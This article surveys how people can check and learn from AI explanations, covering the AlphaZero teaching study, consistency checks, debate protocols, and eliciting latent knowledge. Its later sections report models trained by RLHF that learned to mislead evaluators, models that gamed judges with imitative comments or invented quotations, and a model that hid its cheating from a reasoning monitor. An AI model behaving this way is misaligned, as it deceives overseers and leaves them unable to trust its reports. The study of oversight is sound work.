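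Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanation, 62 received one from the models, and 42 received a short one by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis, people who had done well on their first problem gained from the expert's explanation of circuits but not from the models'. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers divided the participants in several ways after the main analysis had found no significant differences.

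More troubling, the models that acted as judges scored the machine-written explanations higher than the hand-made ones that had taught people in earlier experiments. The study's models are now old, and newer ones may write better lessons. But however highly a model scores an explanation, someone still has to test it on learners to find out whether it teaches them.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

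These experiments taught beginners things that experts already knew. A harder test is whether a machine can teach experts something none of them knew, and the closest attempt so far comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach top grandmasters ideas drawn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

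AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines it had rejected. They recorded the network's activations after each move and looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. The weighted total is then at least as high whenever play follows AlphaZero's plan. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Among all the lists that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. To concentrate on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

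Many of the resulting "concepts" were already known to chess players or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

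Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then went through three phases. In the first, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

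| Grandmaster | Before the lessons | After the lessons | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which does not fit its count of 7 out of 15. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that the player improved from 38% to 44%, and 44% would fit 7 out of 16.

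Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, or seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, which is still fair evidence that scores rose.

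It is much weaker evidence about why the scores rose, because no comparable player took both tests without the lessons. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, since each player had only about four per concept. The players may also have noticed that the odd-looking quiet move was often right, which would have raised their scores without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but it does not explain why one of the best players in the world scored 0 out of 12 on the first test.

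The researchers did make the missing comparison for their artificial student, which learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from a concept's own examples. They could have done something similar with people by showing them AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The study shows that researchers can use activations to produce lessons that world-class players find interesting, and probably useful, but not that the players learned the specific concepts.

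The players also learned with little verbal explanation. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move and then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it in the first place. The pawn move weakens the black king enough to justify giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. One player went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on this concept, although the researchers found it hard to say what its examples had in common. This player may have understood something if understanding is an ability, but if it requires grasping why, it is hard to say what the player grasped.

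Few studies have built directly on the chess study. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a system to choose instructive puzzles for players, notes that few researchers have used superhuman game programs to teach people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Shin and colleagues examined actual Go play and found that human players had improved since superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. The Go study covered many more people than the chess study, but it also lacked an untaught group for comparison, because all Go players gained access to the programs at about the same time.

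### A badly written proof and its rewrite

On 23 August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge announced another result he had obtained with Claude, this time about the six-dimensional sphere. A complex structure on a sphere is a way to cover it with patches and label each patch's points with complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where patches overlap. The ordinary sphere has one, with a single complex number for each point. By the early 1950s mathematicians had ruled out complex structures on every other sphere except the six-dimensional one, which would need three complex numbers for each point. Claude constructed such a structure in its manuscript.

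The manuscript was about 100 pages long, and experts struggled to read it. In Quanta's dispatch *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, which made mathematicians confident that it was true. But Abouzaid said the work of digesting Alpöge's proof and connecting it to the formal one had only just begun.

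The construction places a four-dimensional torus, a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut, over almost every point of an ordinary sphere, with special pieces at three points. The manuscript describes the tori through a table of numbers that depends on three functions, and Engel (2026) writes in *Complex structures on S⁶* that this "somewhat obscured" the geometry. Engel instead builds the tori in stages. He starts with a family of elliptic curves, adds a further dimension to each one, and glues the result to a shifted copy of itself. Each of the manuscript's three functions describes one part of this process. His account is about two dozen pages long and includes a full proof.

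Readers of the original could check that the formulas had the right properties. Engel's version makes it natural to ask what happens if you start from a different family of curves, and several mathematicians soon did. Liu and Rollenske (2026) write in *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on S⁶* that their paper began as an attempt to understand the construction by repeating it in a related setting. Their first attempt produced a space with a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, which S⁶ cannot have. They traced the loop to two numbers in their construction, 4 and 6, which share a factor of 2, whereas the corresponding numbers in the original, 3 and 4, share none. After two more failed attempts, they found a new family of complex structures, which they credit more to luck than to systematic exploration.

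Finding the shared factor is the same kind of achievement as finding the step that fails for √4. Liu and Rollenske say that their proof follows Engel's approach very closely, as do several other recent papers. In one of these, *A two-parameter family of complex structures on S⁶* (2026), Viaclovsky names Engel's paper as the main inspiration. Engel found at least seventeen more families with a computer search. The theorem was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the rewriting changed what people could do with it.

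It was not a controlled experiment, though. Interest in the problem would have grown anyway. All of these authors also used ChatGPT, and Viaclovsky left most of the computations in two sections to it. A mathematician working without the model might therefore be less able to extend the construction.

### Feeling that one understands

Readers' sense that they have understood an explanation is poor evidence that they have. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. After trying to write it, people rated their understanding lower than before. The researchers called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

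Other people's knowledge can produce a similar illusion. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented discoveries, such as rocks that glow. Participants rated their own understanding of the phenomenon higher if they were told that scientists could explain it, even without hearing the explanation. The effect disappeared when they were told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. Someone who hears that Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that the code is public, may likewise feel that they understand the proof a little better.

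Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied these findings to research in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They argued that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand the world better than they do, partly because of the illusion of depth. They also warned that scientists may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, and that they may assume the tools are neutral. If whole fields adopt the same tools, few people will be left to notice what the tools miss, and scientists could understand less even as they produce more research.

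This argument rests on psychology and studies of how scientists work, not on measurements of what scientists who use AI understand. The six-sphere is a partial counterexample, since a machine's construction led people to correct their own mistake. An influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist, and mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. The case for the illusion is stronger when nobody has to use the explanation. A manager who reads an AI system's account of a sales forecast may never find out what they missed, whereas mathematicians who tried to extend Engel's construction soon did.

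### A sound test

A sound test would measure what people have learned separately from how convinced they feel. A simple version could use the proof about √2 again, with people who have not studied it. Participants first take a short test, rate their own understanding and predict how many later problems they will solve. The researchers then randomly assign them to three groups. One group reads a correct explanation, another reads an equally long and fluent one that is wrong (for example, that √2 is not a fraction because its decimals never end), and the third reads only an accurate summary of the result.

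The wrong explanation serves as a control, because a good lesson might raise scores just by holding people's attention or making them try harder. It should motivate people as much as the right one but lead them to different answers. For example, someone who believes it will say that 0.333… is not a fraction, although it equals 1/3. The wrong explanation also imitates what a system might produce if its developers had rewarded it for convincing people.

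All three groups then try new problems, such as √3, √4, 0.333… and the cube root of 2. Someone who has seen neither explanation should write these problems. Participants should work without an AI model, unless the aim is to find out what they can do with one. Testing them again a week later would show how much they had retained. Afterwards, the researchers should tell everyone which explanation was wrong.

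Suppose each group scores 30% beforehand, and afterwards the first scores 65% and the other two 40%. The content of the correct explanation has added about 25 points. If the group with the wrong explanation still rates its understanding as highly as the first group does, the ratings do not measure learning. If both explanations raise scores equally, solving the problems probably does not depend on the content of either. With about 64 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

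The same design could work for recent discoveries. Researchers could ask geometers who had read Engel's paper, but not Liu and Rollenske's, to predict what happens when the two whole numbers are 4 and 6. Those who understood the construction should expect a loop that does not shrink. A wrong explanation could lead readers to think that some other feature of the two numbers decides the result.

Few people can follow such work, so large groups will often be impossible, as they were with the grandmasters. Each participant can instead serve as their own control. Researchers could randomly split six concepts into two sets of three. A grandmaster would study AlphaZero's solutions for one set and, for the other, equally impressive lines of play unrelated to those concepts. If the player improved equally on all six, they would have learned the style of the quiz rather than the concepts.

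## Checking claims that have no formal proof

The geometers who extended Engel's account of the six-sphere knew that someone had formally proved a version of the theorem. A doctor reading an AI system's explanation of why a drug works, or a minister reading its forecast of next year's grain prices, has no formal proof to rely on. They can check whether the system's predictions come true, compare its answers to related questions, or have a second system argue against it. Each of these methods catches only some errors.

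### Predictions made in advance

People who cannot follow the reasoning behind a claim may still be able to observe its consequences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a robot named Adam that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Someone who understood none of the logic could still have compared the predicted results with the observed ones.

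How much a correct prediction proves depends on how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × *P*(result if the claim is true) / *P*(result if it is false).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a test then produces the result it predicts. The claim's probability rises only to 53% if that result was 90% likely under the claim and 80% likely otherwise. If the figures were 90% and 10%, it rises to 90%. A system that chooses its own predictions could pick ones that are likely to succeed either way, and build up a long record of successes that provides almost no evidence for its claims. Users should choose the tests themselves, or ask for predictions that rival explanations contradict.

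The system also has to make its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, and someone else should keep the complete list. Otherwise its developers could publish only the correct predictions, as the write-ups in Epoch's test left out most of the reruns. King points out that nature does not try to deceive scientists. An experiment is therefore a good check on a system that might try to deceive them, provided the system does not also report the result.

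Many predictions are probabilities, and no single outcome can refute "80% likely". The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes that the chance is *q* expects to score

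*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so neither exaggeration nor excessive caution pays. Scores become informative over many forecasts. If 100 independent events each have an 80% chance, 70 or fewer of them will happen only about 1% of the time.

Even a long record of accurate predictions does not show that the explanation behind them is right. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, whose optical theories described refraction well but were wrong about how vision works. James Clerk Maxwell used imaginary mechanical vortices while developing the equations of electromagnetism, and physicists later discarded the vortices and kept the equations. Observations had supported the predictions much more than the mechanism. Someone who relies on a wrong mechanism may make errors once conditions differ from those tested.

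Other claims have no consequences that people can observe in time. Officials who must act now on a forecast for 2050 cannot wait until then to check it. Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict. If an AI system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, or the government may rescue the bank and make the prediction look false.

### Answers that have to agree

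Some errors show up before any outcome is known. If a system gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least one point and a 40% chance of winning by at least five, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whoever wins. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A tester picks a rule that the true answers to several questions must obey, asks the questions separately, and looks for violations. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

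Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that was already far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board cannot change who is winning if the position has no pawns and no castling. They generated 200,000 such positions and had the program rate each one in several orientations, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. An amateur can see that these are mistakes. For a stronger setting of the program, an evolutionary search for difficult positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Finding no violations in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

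They also put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models of the time. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs. In 12.5% of cases, rewording a question moved its answer by more than 20 points. The hardest check used the rule

*P*(*A* | *B*) · *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) · *P*(*A*),

where *P*(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* if *B* happens. Both sides equal the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. GPT-4 violated this rule strongly in 58.8% of cases. That figure is not comparable with the other two, because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy, so a gap of just 0.04 between the two products already counted as strong.

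In a third experiment, the older model GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. A person could see that something was wrong with these pairs of decisions without knowing the right decision.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether fixing one kind of inconsistency would fix the others. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both together, strong violations between opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but strong violations between rewordings of the same question rose to 17.3%.

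A year later, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the first party wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A gambler who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar, making 20 cents whoever wins. The paper calculates a guaranteed profit of this kind in a market where prices move with each trade.

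The measure is useful if consistent forecasters are also accurate. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with later Brier scores on questions from prediction markets, and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the simple check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so forecasters that did worse on this check were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the news questions. Part of the link exists because better models tend to do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when people can test whether the link holds for longer-range forecasts.

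Newer models have improved on the easiest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two of them. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) still found many contradictions in forecasts by GPT-5.1, a 2025 model that could search the news. It compared several ways to remove the contradictions. In the table, rules about totals require the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 100%, and rules about order require that a narrower event is never more likely than a broader one.

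| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations about totals | Change in violations about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without training for the task | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

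The last method removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. This makes sense because a contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and identifying which takes evidence.

A system can also easily be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several checks perfectly. A system that wrongly believed a ceasefire had collapsed could give fully consistent answers to a hundred related questions and be wrong on most of them. Consistency is therefore better evidence of a sound picture of the world when it is a by-product of other training than when developers have trained the system for it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026)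 cites a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although the training did not target them.

### Two systems argue and a weaker judge decides

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to examine the reasons for a claim, which predictions and consistency checks do not test. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

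*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the author defends it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which uses a function from an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

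The narrowing in debate comes from interactive proofs, in which a verifier also ends up checking one small claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% without the debaters and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

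*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported the most encouraging early results on debate with language models. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Debaters could quote passages, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the improvement came partly from evidence the judges could not otherwise have seen. Later that year, a group led by Zachary Kenton gave judges all the material and found that they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

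Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to rely on a debate could first use problems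 with known answers to test whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the criticism.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that argued for one answer left it at about 50%. When the researchers combined several people's judgements by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and letting the group discuss the question after the debate did not raise it further.

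These gains are real but small for anyone who has to rely on the verdict. The single-judge percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way. The result shows that the debates moved people towards the truth, but not that the judges ended up more accurate than a coin toss. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

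Debate cannot expose an error that both sides have a reason to hide, or one that neither can detect. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, and if both believe the same false study, neither will challenge it.

### An error that neither side can find

Debate has a worse problem when both sides know an argument contains an error but cannot locate it. Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with her example of prime numbers.

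Let *x* be the product of two primes so large that neither debater can find them. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters know this is false, because tests such as Miller's can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

The dishonest debater now argues that *x* is prime. It divides the whole numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of *x*. The logic is sound, because *x* would be prime if all ten claims were true, but exactly one of them is false.

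The honest debater has to choose a range to dispute. To identify the false claim, it would have to find a factor of *x*, which it cannot do, so it guesses, with about one chance in ten of being right. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After 20 rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed right every time is about 1 in 10²⁰. The final range almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge checks it and finds that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

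The dishonest debater does not know where the error is either, so questioning it more closely would not help. The judge also can't simply reject arguments of this form, because if *x* were prime, an honest debater could make exactly the same argument and a dishonest opponent could insist that it contained an error. In this example the judge could run Miller's test, but most questions in medicine or policy have no such test. An expert system might have good reason to think that a 200-step case for a new drug is wrong and still be unable to identify the step that fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone trying to produce them.

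### Replacing accusations with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the error. A prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each one a probability instead of picking one to dispute. The prover then chooses one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains the size of the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses that amount. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly.

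In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which fits the estimator's view that *x* is not prime. Suppose the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Leaving aside the different weights of the rounds, its expected gain is

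0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing on average by saying "too high" either. It can gain only if it has more information than the estimator about where the error is, and in this case it doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can still win under two main assumptions. If the estimator gives low probabilities to claims the prover knows to be true, the prover can report that they are too low and earn the difference as a reward. Rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

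The first assumption is that the prover has the right answer to every smaller claim in its argument. The second is that the argument is stable, meaning that a small chance of misjudging each smaller claim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of coming out wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being judged wrongly, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

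If two thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. The argument about ten ranges is less stable. A 10% chance of error in each range would make the conclusion certainly wrong if the errors never occurred together, so *ρ* is 10. Any argument that needs all of its *q* steps has *ρ* = *q*. Mathematical proofs are often like this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate and their method for the rest.

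If a prover has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. This failure is cautious, but people could lose a correct finding that both systems understood. The estimator's work also grows roughly in proportion to 2³^*q*^, where *q* is now the number of claims it considers at once. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover in the drug example could not present a hundred studies together. It would have to group them into a few claims at a time, and each level of the grouped argument would also have to be stable.

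The guarantee covers average rewards during training and depends on training settling into the right equilibrium. A judge can't use it to tell who is right in any single debate. The mathematics also needed checking, because an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed it.

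### When training rewards persuasion

All of these methods become less reliable when developers train a system on people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Without being asked to deceive anyone, some models had learned to invent or select evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

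Replacing the people with a model does not solve this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that training easily exploits language models that judge answers to school mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same problem on harder questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge and used the correct answers only to measure its progress. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had started to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

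Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak much longer. This stability matters more than the extra two points of accuracy, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

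Without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. They think fooling the judge is the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy increased but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

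### Training for legibility

Developers can also reward a model for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems. Such a reward might be necessary because, after they trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as they had before the training.

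Their alternative was a game with three roles. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Two provers earned rewards for convincing the verifier, a "helpful" one with correct solutions and a "sneaky" one with incorrect solutions. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the newest misleading solutions. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check, although no person took part in the training.

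Training for legibility limited the helpful prover to about half the accuracy gain of a model trained purely for correct answers. The same training also made the sneaky prover more deceptive, as people became worse at spotting errors in its solutions. Developers would release only the helpful prover, but they need to be sure which one they have. The verifier also learned from problems with known answers, so developers would have to hope that the prover's clear writing carries over to findings that nobody can check.

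Requiring a legible format takes far fewer resources than playing such a game, but it seems to achieve less. Kenton and colleagues told their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps and trained it with a judge but no critic. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the steps and then fell quickly. The steps may have made the solutions look easier to check, but the reward still depended only on whether the judge approved.

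## Whether the report says what the system knows

If developers reward a system for a judge's approval, it may learn to report what the judge would conclude, even when it has worked out something different. Such a report can be clear, plausible and consistent and still leave out information the system used. Researchers call this information latent knowledge. "Knowledge" here means only that the system has computed something that affects its predictions or actions, not that it has beliefs as people do.

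### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem using an example in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage.

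Suppose that under one sequence a thief puts a picture of the diamond on a screen in front of the camera, then takes the real one. The predicted footage looks perfect, but the predictor must have taken the screen into account to get it right, since it would otherwise have predicted an empty pedestal. The predictor's computation therefore contains information, missing from the footage, that something is wrong. The owners would like to ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer based on that information.

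They could train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in English. The obvious way is to collect simple cases in which people can tell what happened and reward the reporter for matching their answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters this training could produce.

The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for a diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. When a screen is in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

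Training does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If people label 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters match every label, and a million more cases of the same kind would not change this. If people label ten of the cases wrongly, the direct translator matches 99% of the labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. The direct translator gives better answers only in cases where people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

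### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation in which that training would still produce something like the human simulator.

One proposal is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who watch the footage, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. The viewers think of three others, find no sign of them and conclude that nothing is wrong. The direct translator would still report this case correctly, but a reporter that imitates the viewers would not.

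The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants, including ones trained through debate, could first teach people more physics. But the predictor may have learned things in training that even people with this help could not discover without far more computing power.

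Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything they see, whereas a direct translator only has to locate a few facts inside the predictor. If both fit the labels equally well, a penalty on size should favour the translator.

The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from us. A human simulator's size depends only on how people think, but a translator's size grows with that difference. Suppose the simulator needs ten million parameters and the translator for a simple predictor needs one million. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or physical fields, the translator might need fifty million just to extract the number of people in it. The penalty would then select the human simulator.

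These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. In practice, training might often find the direct translator even when nothing in the labels favours it. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems will stop working, with little warning, soon after systems surpass people. In December 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year. Almost five years later, Denamganaï (2026) observed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any experiment that labels accounts of a model's internal state as true or false must either solve this problem or assume it away.

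### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could replace a separate reporter only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that ought to affect the answer. For example, they mark one option in a multiple-choice question as correct, then remove the mark and see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes and the reasoning never mentioned the mark, the reasoning left out a cause of the answer.

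Developers can make this worse by rewarding or punishing what a model writes. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for writing about its cheating in its reasoning could lead it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. A monitor who saw only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Like the labels in the diamond example, the penalty was flawed because it depended on what a reader could see.

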